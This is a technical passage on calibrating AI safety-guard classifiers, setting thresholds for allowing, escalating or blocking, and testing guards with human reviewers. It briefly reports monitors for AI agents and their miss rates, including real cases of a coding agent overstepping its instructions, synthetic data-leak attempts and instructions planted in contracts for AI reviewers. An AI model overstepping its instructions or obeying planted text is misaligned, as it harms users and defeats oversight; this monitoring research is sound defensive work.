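A guard trained and calibrated on a two-way label can support a policy with any number of actions, as long as the cost of each action depends only on whether the item is harmful. To see why, let action k cost h_k on a harmful item and s_k on a harmless one, and let r be the share of items with logit z that are harmful. Taking action k on all these items has an average cost of

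r × h_k + (1 − r) × s_k

The score affects this cost only through r. If p′ equals r at every score, the operator can put p′ into the formula and choose the action with the lowest cost. No other rule based only on the score has a lower average cost. Bao-Gang Hu writes the risk of each of three decisions in the same form, and a fourth decision adds only one more sum to compare.

Each action's expected loss is a straight line in p′, so each action is best over at most one continuous range, and a policy with n actions needs at most n − 1 thresholds. For example, suppose the operator adds a warning that users must read before getting an answer. The warning causes a loss of 0.1 on a harmless request, from annoyance, and lowers the average loss on a harmful one from 100 to 60, because some users give up. With a perfect reviewer, the guard should allow requests with p′ below 0.0025, warn up to 0.0067,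 escalate up to 0.5 and block the rest. If the warning only lowered the loss on a harmful request to 90, it would never be the best action.

The operator has to measure how well the warning works, but doesn't have to label requests as "should get a warning". The argument fails when some harmful items do much more damage than others, because two items with the same p′ can then need different actions. Even when the argument holds, the chosen action is only the best one available from the score, and it may be a poor one if the guard ranks items badly.

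A policy with an escalation band needs a calibration map that gives accurate probabilities at two thresholds, whereas with a single threshold at 0.5 the map only has to put items on the correct side of that point. Harmful items are often rarest near the lower of the two thresholds.

### Moving old thresholds to the new scale

Temperature scaling doesn't change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it moves items across every other threshold. For example, with a block threshold of 0.95, a guard blocks an item that scores 0.998 before scaling. After scaling with T = 4, the item's p′ is 0.818, so the guard escalates it instead.

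To keep the old policy, the operator has to pass the threshold through the same map as the scores. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94, and dividing by 4 gives 0.74, or a probability of 0.676. For a Platt map with a positive slope, the new threshold is

t′ = σ(a × ln(t/(1 − t)) + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −2, a threshold of 0.95 becomes 0.371.

Forgetting to remap the thresholds can overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose the old policy allowed items below 0.05 and escalated those between 0.05 and 0.95. If the operator applies temperature scaling but keeps those thresholds, the guard escalates every item with a raw probability between 0.000008 and 0.999992. To escalate the same items as before, the operator needs to change the thresholds to 0.324 and 0.676.

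Those remapped numbers also provide a check on the old policy. If p′ is calibrated, the guard has been automatically allowing items with up to a 32% chance of being harmful. With a perfect reviewer, the old thresholds would be right only if a review cost about a third as much as a miss, and a false alarm cost the same as a miss. Few operators would choose those costs deliberately. It is therefore best to make the change in two steps. Remapping the thresholds first keeps every decision the same, and the operator can then move them toward their cost-based values while watching the number of reviews.

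*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a guard platform with an adjustable threshold of this kind. The platform flags an item as unsafe when the renormalised probability reaches the operator's chosen sensitivity, a rule the paper bases on probabilistic decision theory. But the rule works as intended only if the raw probability is calibrated. For a guard that needs T = 4, a raw threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a calibrated probability of 0.676.

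The operator can also move the threshold without recalibrating the scores. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme but tend to rank items correctly. Recalibrating saves work if the operator later changes how heavily it weighs each kind of error, because it can calculate new thresholds without returning to the labelled data.

### Errors in the map at low probabilities

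A small error in the fitted temperature has a large effect on a low threshold. Temperature rescales the log-odds, so the error grows with distance from 0.5. The table shows the p′ a guard would output if its temperature were wrong by 20%.

| True probability of harm | p′ with T 20% too large | p′ with T 20% too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 6.8% | 10.1% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

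If T is too large, the guard escalates items that it should allow. An allow threshold of 0.5% then lets through only items with a true risk below 0.17%. If T is too small, the same threshold lets through items with a true risk of up to 1.4%. With the costs above, allowing an item with a 1.4% risk costs 0.9 more than reviewing it, while reviewing one with a 0.17% risk costs only 0.3 more than allowing it. But usually far more items have very low scores than higher ones, so the needless reviews may cost more in total.

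An error in the intercept multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor at every score. With only 10 harmful items in the calibration set, that factor could easily be 1.9, so an item at an allow threshold of 0.5% could actually have a 0.95% chance of being harmful. The shape of the fitted sigmoid is also uncertain at such low scores, because few harmful items have them and the fit extrapolates from higher scores. The operator should therefore start with a cautious allow threshold and relax it only after auditing a random sample of allowed items. Supporting a limit of 0.5% takes about 600 labels with no harmful items among them.

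### When reviewers can handle only a fixed number of items

Cost-based thresholds set the risk at which the guard escalates an item, but not how many items it escalates. That number can rise suddenly, as in the Tamil–English test, where the share of posts sent to review more than doubled. A team that can review only a fixed number of items needs a rule for choosing which ones.

It is best to review the items where a review avoids the most expected loss. Without a review, the guard chooses the action with the lower expected loss, which is p × C_miss for allowing and (1 − p) × C_false for blocking. A perfect review therefore avoids the smaller of the two. The table applies this to a day's traffic of 100,000 items, again counting a miss as 100 and a false alarm as 1.

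| p | Items | Decision without review | Cost avoided per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90,000 | Allow | 0.10 |
| 0.007 | 6,000 | Allow | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 2,500 | Block | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | Block | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 500 | Block | 0.10 |

At a review cost of 0.5, the guard should escalate the three middle groups, which contain 9,500 items. If the team can review only 2,500 items a day, it should take the group at 0.03, which avoids a cost of 2,425. Starting with the highest scores would cover all the items at 0.90 and 0.30 and 1,000 of those at 0.03, and avoid a cost of only 1,720. Starting with the least confident verdicts would select the same items and so avoid the same cost.

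The operator can get the same result from the threshold formulas by raising C_review until the number of escalations fits the team's capacity. A value of 0.8 gives a band from 0.008 to 0.2, which contains only the group at 0.03. Reviewing an item from the next group, at 0.30, would avoid an expected cost of 0.70 and cost 0.5, so hiring more reviewers would reduce the total cost. With the imperfect reviewer described above, the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes must be subtracted from the cost each review avoids. The group at 0.30 is then no longer worth reviewing, because each review avoids 0.70 but adds 1.57 in expected mistakes.

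A review queue ordered by avoided cost needs calibrated probabilities, but one that takes a fixed number of the highest scores needs only their ranking, which temperature scaling does not change. Neither queue gets longer during an attack, when there is much more harm to find, so the operator also needs to track the cost of the unreviewed items.

Reviewers can also perform worse when they have more items to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates this for a guard that checks the actions of AI agents. On 125 difficult actions, the guard could avoid every miss only by flagging almost everything. When misses were weighted more heavily than false alarms, the policy with the lowest total penalty escalated nearly every action, but that calculation left out reviewer fatigue. When the simulated reviewer had a limited capacity, the safest policy escalated fewer items, for example 64% at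 a capacity of 10. The reviewers were language-model personas, and three of them agreed only moderately on the right labels, so the percentages may not apply to people.

Because reviewers tire, β depends on the thresholds, which depend on β. At β = 0.20 and α = 0.10, the band from the earlier example shrinks to between 0.007 and 0.019. The operator can start with the error rate of a rested reviewer, compute the band, count the items in it, and repeat with the error rate expected at that workload until the band stops changing.

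### Thresholds found by trying many values

Developers often choose thresholds by trying many values and keeping those that score best on some measure. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did this for Jev, the commercial model that also detected web attacks in the earlier study. It varied the lower and upper thresholds for prompts and a third threshold for reviewing the main model's outputs, all in steps of 0.01. The best combination cut the outputs sent to review from 79 to 28, or from 8.1% to 2.9% of all prompts, and improved the balance between safety and usefulness.

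That search tried roughly half a million combinations on about 970 prompts, and the main results come from the same prompts, so they are probably too optimistic. Its steps of 0.01 are also too coarse for an allow threshold of 0.005. The search maximised macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, which does not account for the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm.

A performance measure that assigns no explicit weights to misses and false alarms still weights them implicitly. Suppose an operator chooses the threshold that minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. If a share π of traffic is harmful, each miss adds to the sum in proportion to 1/π and each false alarm in proportion to 1/(1 − π), so the best threshold is p = π. This treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm when 1% of traffic is harmful, and 9 times as bad when 10% is. The implied weight of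 a miss therefore depends on how common harm is, not how bad it is.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a sum of this kind to tune a guard that lets an agent execute an action, makes it ask the user first or refuses the action. After fixing the refusals, the study chose the threshold between executing and asking that minimised the sum of two error rates, one for too much autonomy and one for too little. Higher thresholds are more cautious. The best value was 0.68 overall, but 0.78 for high-risk services, 0.50 for medium-risk ones and 0.38 for low-risk ones, so one threshold for every service would have been a poor compromise. The study chose the overall value on its test set, so the reported error rates may be slightly too low.

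### NEXUS, a policy with four actions

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a Platt-scaled score to help choose between four actions. Before running any tools, the AI agent writes a plan that lists each tool's inputs, permissions and side effects. The monitor uses nine fixed rules and a check of the inputs to find violations and grade them by severity. Separately, a logistic regression on nine features of the plan produces a risk score. The monitor then takes the first action in this table whose condition is met.

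| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Two or more critical violations | Block |
| One critical violation, risk at least 0.75 | Block |
| One critical violation, risk below 0.75 | Ask the user to confirm |
| A high-severity violation | Ask the user to confirm |
| A medium-severity violation | Return the plan for revision |
| Risk at least 0.70 | Ask the user to confirm |
| None of these | Allow |

On 128 synthetic test plans, NEXUS chose the labelled action 64.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the rules alone. The whole improvement came from 35 plans that the score moved from confirmation to blocking, all of them correctly. But about 55% of the plans in the full benchmark are labelled "block", so a monitor that blocked everything would also have beaten the rules alone. The monitor allowed 6 of 103 unsafe plans with or without the score.

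NEXUS did worse on 200 plans that Hossain and colleagues wrote without matching the wording of the rules. They report that it chose the right action for 43.5% of the plans, although the decisions in their table give 48.5%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 55.5%. The right action for 40 of the plans was to ask for a revision, which NEXUS never did. It allowed 15 of those plans and asked for confirmation of the other 25.

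Hossain and colleagues also define a loss for choosing the two thresholds. It penalises allowing an unsafe plan and interfering with a safe one, and adds a penalty for the action itself (0 to allow, 0.1 to revise, 0.3 to confirm and 1 to block). Whether a plan is safe or not, blocking it always gives a higher loss than asking for confirmation, which always gives a higher loss than asking for a revision. By Elkan's test for useless actions, the monitor should therefore never block or ask for confirmation. Moving the 35 plans from confirmation to blocking raised the loss by 0.19 per plan when the action penalties have a weight of 1. The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 can't have come from minimising this loss, although Hossain and colleagues report that they were optimal for all 25 combinations of weights they tried.

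The loss omits the chance that a user approves an unsafe plan. If users approve a share β of unsafe plans, and allowing one adds λ to the loss, blocking has a lower expected loss than asking once the risk exceeds 0.7/(βλ). With λ = 10, a threshold of 0.75 would be right if users approved about 9% of the unsafe plans they saw. An operator could measure that share and use it to set the threshold.

A threshold based on costs would also need an accurate risk score, and the evidence that Platt scaling provides one is weak. Hossain and colleagues fitted the Platt map on 60 plans and report that it cut ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. But the scaled score alone, at a threshold of 0.70, flagged only 39 of the 103 unsafe test plans. The other 64 must have scored below 0.70, so the Brier score would be at least 0.045, above the reported 0.041, even if every other prediction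 was perfect. Either one of the reported figures is wrong or the score predicts something other than whether a plan is unsafe.

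## When escalation needs other labels or a second model

A calibrated probability of harm determines the best action only if how bad each action is depends solely on whether the item is harmful. That condition fails when some harmful items do much more damage than others, when people disagree about what the policy forbids, or when the reviewer judges some items better than others. The operator then needs additional labels, or a second model that estimates whether the classifier or the reviewer is more likely to be right.

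### Items with the same probability that need different actions

Suppose two requests both have p = 0.02. If the first is harmful, answering it produces an insult, a loss of 5. If the second is harmful, answering it helps someone make a nerve agent, a loss of 10,000. The expected loss from allowing the request is 0.1 for the first and 200 for the second. With a loss of 0.5 for a perfect review and 1 for a false alarm, the guard should allow the first request and escalate the second. An operator whose guard names the category of harm can set a separate loss for each category. If severity also varies within a category, annotators have to label it, for example as minor or severe, and the guard needs a probability for each level.

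Disputes about the policy may also not show up in p. Suppose annotators label items safe, disputed or harmful, where "disputed" means that informed people read the policy differently. Group A has 100 items with the same score, of which 60 are safe, 30 disputed and 10 harmful. Group B also has 100 items with a single score, of which 90 are safe and 10 harmful. If the operator codes disputed items as safe, p is 0.10 in both groups, although only group A needs someone to clarify the policy. If the operator codes them as harmful, p is 0.40 in group A and 0.10 in group B. A refitted map can reproduce that difference only if the guard's logits differ between the groups. If the logits are the same, both groups get 0.25.

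Recoding can also give a group with disputed items the same harm rate as a group without them. Group C, with 60 safe items and 40 clearly harmful ones, also has a harm rate of 0.40, but nobody disputes the policy there. Keeping safe, harmful and disputed as separate labels avoids this confusion. The expected loss of an action is the sum, over the labels, of each label's probability times the action's loss for that label. Suppose the loss is 10 for allowing a harmful item, 2 for blocking a safe one, and 5 for allowing or blocking a disputed one, because users appeal and similar cases get different answers. Sending an item to the policy team has a loss of 1.5 whatever its label.

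| Group | Safe | Disputed | Harmful | Loss if allowed | Loss if blocked | Loss if sent to policy team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 | 2.7 | **1.5** |
| B | 90% | 0% | 10% | **1.0** | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| C | 60% | 0% | 40% | 4.0 | **1.2** | 1.5 |

Groups A, B and C each have a different best action. No rule based on a two-way probability can choose the best action for all three, because one coding gives A and B the same value and the other gives A and C the same value.

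### "Controversial" and "needs caution"

Some guards already have a third label, but it describes the content rather than marking it for escalation. Qwen3Guard sorts content into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be subject to disagreement across applications. Qwen3Guard's strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe and its loose mode treats it as safe, and neither mode involves a reviewer.

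Which mode scores better depends on the policy used to label the benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode on ToxicChat prompts, but 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode on Aegis. The published average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the rival guard PolyGuard. The third label therefore helps an operator who knows in advance which mode fits the policy.

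Few items in the training data had the label "controversial", so the Qwen team added the label to more of them. They split the data into two halves and trained two models on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the items on which the pair disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks items whose verdict changes with the mix of training examples, and these may not be the items people disagree about. Before using the label to trigger policy reviews, an operator should have people label a sample of controversial items and count how many its own policy doesn't settle.

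In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) introduced a "Needs Caution" category so that ambiguous items wouldn't have to count as unsafe and lead to a blocked request. They trained two versions of Llama Guard, a Defensive one that counts these items as unsafe and a Permissive one that counts them as safe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the Permissive version had an F1 of 0.77 and the Defensive one 0.68, but their AUPRC was almost the same, at 0.847 and 0.844. Counting the ambiguous items differently evidently moved the decision boundary much more than it changed the ranking.

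Their test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 that need caution. Counting the last group as unsafe rather than safe raises the harmful share from 53% to 66% and multiplies the odds of harm by 1.7. Switching the coding changes the policy, so a Platt map fitted under one coding is wrong under the other. Changing only the intercept probably won't correct it, because ambiguous items tend to have middling scores.

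The same name can also mean different things in different versions. The prompt in *Aegis2.0* (2025) lists "Needs Caution" among the unsafe categories and requires a verdict of safe or unsafe. A program that reads only the verdict can't distinguish a doubtful item from a clearly harmful one.

### Fitting probabilities for three labels

To calibrate three labels, the operator needs a logit for each. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes two variants of Qwen3Guard. The generative variant writes its label as text, so the operator must record the logits of the three possible labels at that position. The streaming variant has a classification head that classifies the text again after every token, so the operator must first choose one result for the whole response, as with HaloGuard 2.0.

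Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the logits for safe, disputed and harmful, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be their softmax probabilities. Each map in the table computes new logits, which go through the softmax again. The fit minimises the three-label NLL, which is the average of −ln q for the correct label.

| Map | New logit for label j | Parameters with three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | zⱼ/T | 1 |
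| Vector scaling | wⱼzⱼ + bⱼ | 6, of which 5 are independent |
| Dirichlet calibration | wⱼ₁ ln q₁ + wⱼ₂ ln q₂ + wⱼ₃ ln q₃ + bⱼ | 12, of which 8 are independent |

Some parameters are redundant because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the softmax unchanged.

With three labels, as with two, temperature scaling can't correct a guard that uses one label too often. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the disputed label has the logit of 2, which gives it a probability of 0.117. A temperature of 4 raises that probability to 0.307. Vector scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested alongside temperature scaling, can lower it to 0.047 by subtracting 1 from the label's logit.

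*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) presents Dirichlet calibration, which extends beta calibration to more than two classes. It lets the score for one label affect the probability of another, so a moderately high score for "harmful" can count as evidence that an item is disputed. Fitting its extra parameters requires more labelled items.

If the labels have a natural order, an ordinal model needs only one score, s, which can be the guard's ordinary two-way logit:

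P(disputed or harmful) = σ(as + b₁)
P(harmful) = σ(as + b₂)

When b₁ is greater than b₂, the difference between the two probabilities is the probability that the item is disputed. The model has three parameters, one more than Platt scaling. But it assumes that disputed items lie between safe and harmful ones on a single scale. Any two items with the same probability of harm therefore get the same probability of dispute. If the model fits group A, where 10% of items are harmful and 30% are disputed, it must also predict 30% disputed for group B.

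An operator with three logits should therefore start with vector scaling and move to Dirichlet calibration only if it lowers NLL on held-out items. The ordinal model suits a guard with a single score, provided disputes occur mostly at middle scores.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration is a strict requirement when there are several labels. Of all the items given probabilities of 0.6 for safe, 0.3 for disputed and 0.1 for harmful, 60% must be safe, 30% disputed and 10% harmful, and the same must hold for every other combination of probabilities. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the probabilities correctly predict the average loss for a chosen set of decisions.

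Let ℓ(j, k) be the loss from taking action k on an item with label j, and let δ be a rule that picks an action from the probabilities q. The probabilities are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

average of Σⱼ qⱼ ℓ(j, δ(q)) = average of ℓ(y, δ(q))

where y is the item's true label. The equation must hold for every loss function in the set, combined with every rule that is optimal for some loss function in the set. The left side is the loss the operator expects before seeing any labels, and the right side is the actual loss.

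The operator can therefore plan for a policy's loss in advance. Expected and actual loss are equal for each of the rules covered, so the rule with the lowest expected loss also has the lowest actual loss among them. Both guarantees apply to averages over all items.

For any one policy, the average probabilities only need to match the observed label shares among the items that receive each action. If the guard sends the policy team 1,000 items whose average probability of being disputed is 0.30, about 300 should turn out to be disputed. With only two labels, requiring this match at every possible threshold amounts to ordinary calibration of p, so decision calibration matters mainly with three or more labels.

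Zhao and colleagues also show that calibrated verdict confidence is enough exactly when the penalties match those in Chow's rule. That rule sets one penalty for any wrong label and another for declining to decide, a scheme that fits few guards.

Zhao and colleagues' recalibration algorithm searches for the division of items into action groups that gives the largest differences between predicted and observed label shares. It corrects each group's predictions by the difference, then repeats the search. They tested it on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, using 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions. Applied after temperature scaling, the algorithm brought expected losses closer to actual losses than Dirichlet calibration did, but lowered actual losses only slightly. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration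 is computationally inefficient in general, though three labels should cause little difficulty.

The method can account for severity only if the labels include severity levels.

### Comparing the guard with the reviewer

The thresholds based on fixed losses used one miss rate β and one false-alarm rate α for everything a reviewer sees. If the reviewer is more reliable on some kinds of item than on others, the operator needs separate rates for each kind. The guard should then escalate an item only when escalating has a lower expected loss at those rates than allowing or blocking it. Suppose two prompts have p = 0.03, with the earlier losses of 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review. Blocking either prompt has an expected loss of 0.97. The first is in English, which the reviewer reads well, so β is 0.05 and α is 0.10. Escalating it has an expected loss of 0.75, so the guard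 should escalate it. The second is in a language the reviewer reads poorly, so β is 0.30, with α unchanged. Escalating it has an expected loss of 1.50, so the guard should block it.

Researchers call learning such a rule from data "learning to defer", and *Predict Responsibly* (2017) is an early treatment of it. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the best rule when all mistakes count equally and there is no extra penalty for asking the expert. The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's most likely label. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that an expert can beat even the best possible classifier by using information the classifier lacks. For instance, a human reviewer may see an account's history when the guard receives only one message.

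Mozannar and Sontag train one model with an extra output for "defer". For a guard, the three outputs would be safe, harmful and defer. If s is the softmax over them, the loss for an item with true label y is

−ln s_y − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) × ln s_defer

They prove that minimising this loss with unlimited data gives the best rule. They also show that a loss based on the approach in *Predict Responsibly* lacks this property. In an image test, their implementation of that approach learned never to defer.

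If the expert is right with probability r, the best value of the "defer" output, s_defer, is r/(1 + r), so the operator can recover r as s_defer/(1 − s_defer). With r = 0.9 and a 0.8 probability of harm, the outputs are 0.474 for defer, 0.421 for harmful and 0.105 for safe. Deferring is correct, but reading 0.474 as the expert's accuracy would understate it by nearly half.

An operator who can't retrain the guard can keep the guard's calibrated p and train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right. Mozannar and Sontag compared this approach with their joint training method, which did better when labels were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the classes, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate models. A jointly trained classifier can concentrate on the items the expert gets wrong.

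The advantage was much smaller on 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was less reliable on tweets in African-American English. The joint system was right on 92.9% of tweets and the separate models on 92.4%, a difference within the experiment's noise. The classifier alone was right on 89.5%.

Deferral also affected fairness. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 22.6 percentage points higher on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets. The gap was 3 points for an expert simulated to be equally reliable on both groups. Combining the classifier and the expert using separate confidence models widened the gap to 44.9 points, so deferring to a nearly even-handed reviewer doesn't guarantee similar false-alarm rates across groups.

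Both approaches need items that have a trusted label and the reviewer's own decision, including items that the guard would normally decide alone. When few items have expert decisions, a model of the expert's errors can fill in the missing decisions. This raised accuracy on another image task from 95.1% with separate models to 96.3%. The operator also has to update this data as reviewers gain experience or leave.

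### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) built a simpler second model for content moderation. It predicts whether the first model's answer is correct, without estimating how well a reviewer would do. The first model is a general-purpose language model that reads a policy and answers with one of four digits, which stand for "no", "yes", "inconclusive" because evidence is missing, and "inconclusive" because the policy's definition doesn't settle the case. The paper proposes sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using policy gaps to revise the guidelines.

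The second model receives features from three sources:

- **Token probabilities:** the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread), computed over the five most probable tokens and over the four valid digits.
- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 100 and a band from very low to very high.
- **Inconclusive answers:** whether the model lacked evidence or found a gap in the policy.

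They also computed features from written reasoning but left them out, because asking for reasoning raised the model's confidence and worsened its calibration. A ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, combines the remaining features into a score. Platt scaling or isotonic regression then turns the score into a probability that the answer is correct. If that probability falls below a threshold, the item goes to a reviewer.

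Bachar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,500 videos in 12 languages and seven of them on OpenAI's 1,680 moderation texts. On the texts, the second model separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones better than any single token-probability measure did. AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o mini but by only 0.002 for GPT-4o. On the videos, AUROC improved for three models and fell for six.

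The cost savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that of an uncorrected mistake, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when customers leave. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, they report costs of $38 with the second model, $132 with the best single measure and $127 with no reviews. However, their formula double-counts the benefit of each mistake a reviewer catches, because it leaves the mistake out of the cost of uncorrected errors and then also subtracts the mistake's cost.

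The reported F1 scores allow a recount. The table covers about 900 test answers, 150 of them wrong, and uses a penalty of 1 for each uncorrected mistake.

| Policy for GPT-4o mini | Mistakes missed | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Review when the top two probabilities are close | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Review when the second model predicts an error | 45 | 148 | 140 |

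The second model still costs 43% less than the single measure, but only 7% less than having no reviewers. The double counting also favours a threshold that sends too many answers to review. With a perfect reviewer and these costs, a review is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, but the published formula puts that cutoff at 32%. On the videos, even under that formula, costs for two models were higher with the second model than with no reviews.

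Checking other cost ratios doesn't settle the question. At a fixed threshold, the total cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive. But the published costs for GPT-4o mini are 78, 38 and 178 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9, so at least one must be wrong.

The probabilities may also need correcting before use on live traffic. Bachar and colleagues removed many correct answers to balance the training data, which raises the predicted error rate. They also report no measure of calibration. Their cost model assumes that reviewers never err and weights misses and false alarms equally. They excluded dedicated guards such as Llama Guard because its harm categories didn't match those in the video data.

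For most models, removing the token probabilities caused the largest rise in costs on the texts, and removing stated confidence raised them by about 5% to 15%. The inconclusive answers made up less than 5% of the data but also helped, especially for two small Gemini models. Bachar and colleagues report no test of whether people agreed with the models' reasons. An operator who wants to route items by reason should check this first, because an item wrongly labeled as a policy gap when it lacks evidence would go to people who can't resolve it.

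## Testing the classifier and its reviewer together

A guard and a reviewer can each do well in separate tests and still work badly together, because the reviewer sees only the items that the guard escalates. The operator therefore has to run the finished policy on the test set, send the escalated items to the real reviewer and score the final decisions.

### Measures for the whole system

Suppose a test set has 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful.

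| Final decision | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Guard allows | 60 | 94,000 |
| Reviewer allows | 40 | 3,600 |
| Reviewer blocks | 400 | 400 |
| Guard blocks | 500 | 1,000 |

The final miss rate is the share of harmful items that either the guard or the reviewer allowed, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The final false-alarm rate is 1,400 of 99,000 harmless items, or 1.4%, and the escalation rate is 4.4%. If the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the total loss is 13,620, or 0.136 per item. Sixty of the 100 misses never reached the reviewer, so even a perfect reviewer would leave a miss rate of 6%.

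Review load is the number of escalated items multiplied by the time each takes. At two minutes each, these 4,440 reviews take 148 hours. The operator should measure peak load as well as average load, because queues build up at peak times.

Delay for escalated items should also be reported separately, because the overall average obscures it. In tests by Lan and colleagues, a small detector took 0.04 seconds per item and a language-model reviewer took 3.9 seconds. With 4.4% of items escalated, the average delay would be about 0.2 seconds, but almost no user would experience that delay. The 95th percentile would also miss the slow cases, since fewer than 5% of items are escalated.

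Each measure also needs a confidence interval. In this example, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 8.3% to 12.0%, and varying the miss rate alone over that range changes the cost per item from about 0.12 to 0.16. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items gives intervals for all the measures at once.

The overall escalation rate and the cost depend on the share of test items that are harmful. In the table, the guard escalates 44% of harmful items and 4% of harmless ones. If half the test items were harmful, the same guard would escalate 24% of all items. An operator who adds harmful items to a test set has to recompute the overall escalation rate and the cost using the share of harmful items in live traffic.

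### What a second stage can correct

A reviewer who sees only flagged items can clear false alarms but can't catch what the classifier missed. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested this arrangement for Ivo AI, whose software reviews contracts. They planted instructions to AI reviewers in legal contracts, screened every contract with Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the larger Claude Opus 4.8 recheck the ones Haiku flagged. Haiku alone flagged 80% of contracts that contained a harmless instruction addressed to a machine. The recheck reduced this to zero without losing any real detections, at less than a sixth of the cost of running Opus on everything. The test included only 60 contracts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%.

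Rechecking can also clear items that the first stage was right to flag. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, classifiers approve or block actions in place of the user. According to company figures reproduced in gu-log (2026), the second stage of the action classifier cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the second stage is worth using only when fewer than about 0.8% of actions are harmful, based on the real cases, or 2%, based on the synthetic ones. The 0.8% limit is very uncertain because 9 misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%.

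Sending inputs with uncertain, mid-range scores to a reviewer can correct both kinds of mistake. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. A small probe on Gemini's internal activations classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the rest. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Raising Flash's share beyond the best level increased the error again, presumably because Flash's classifications then replaced the probe's on requests where the probe was more reliable.

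A weak reviewer can make the combined system less accurate than the classifier alone. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) paired a probe for high-stakes requests with a 1-billion-parameter model that was less accurate than the probe. When every request went to review and the reviewer's score replaced the probe's, the system was only as accurate as the reviewer. They also trained a second probe to predict how much each review would help. The resulting policy sent only about 35% of requests to review, even when its budget allowed 80%, and was more accurate than a policy that used the whole budget on the most uncertain requests.

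Human reviewers need testing under working conditions, including late in a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier blocked the same share of actions however long the session lasted, and that auto mode led to fewer harmful actions than asking users for permission. That comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline flagged, so it leaves out any harm the pipeline missed.

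### Choosing thresholds with a margin and freezing them

A policy that barely meets its target on the threshold set will usually fail a proper test. Suppose the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the final miss rate is below 5%, using 1,000 harmful test items. The system can miss at most 38. A system whose true miss rate is exactly 5% has about a 4% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 3% has about a 94% chance. The operator should therefore aim for about 3% when choosing thresholds.

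Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much such a margin helps. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which answers went to a clinician. On half the cases, they chose the confidence threshold that required the fewest reviews while keeping estimated accuracy at least five percentage points above the target. They then tested this review policy, unchanged, on the other half. A policy passed if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for its accuracy reached the target. Over a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with the margin and 46% without it.

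At a target of 76%, an agent based on GLM-5.2 needed a clinician for only 10.9% of cases and got an estimated 76.2% right. It failed because the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, below the target. A margin of 7.5 points would have been enough for it to pass, but a clinician would have had to review 32.0% of cases.

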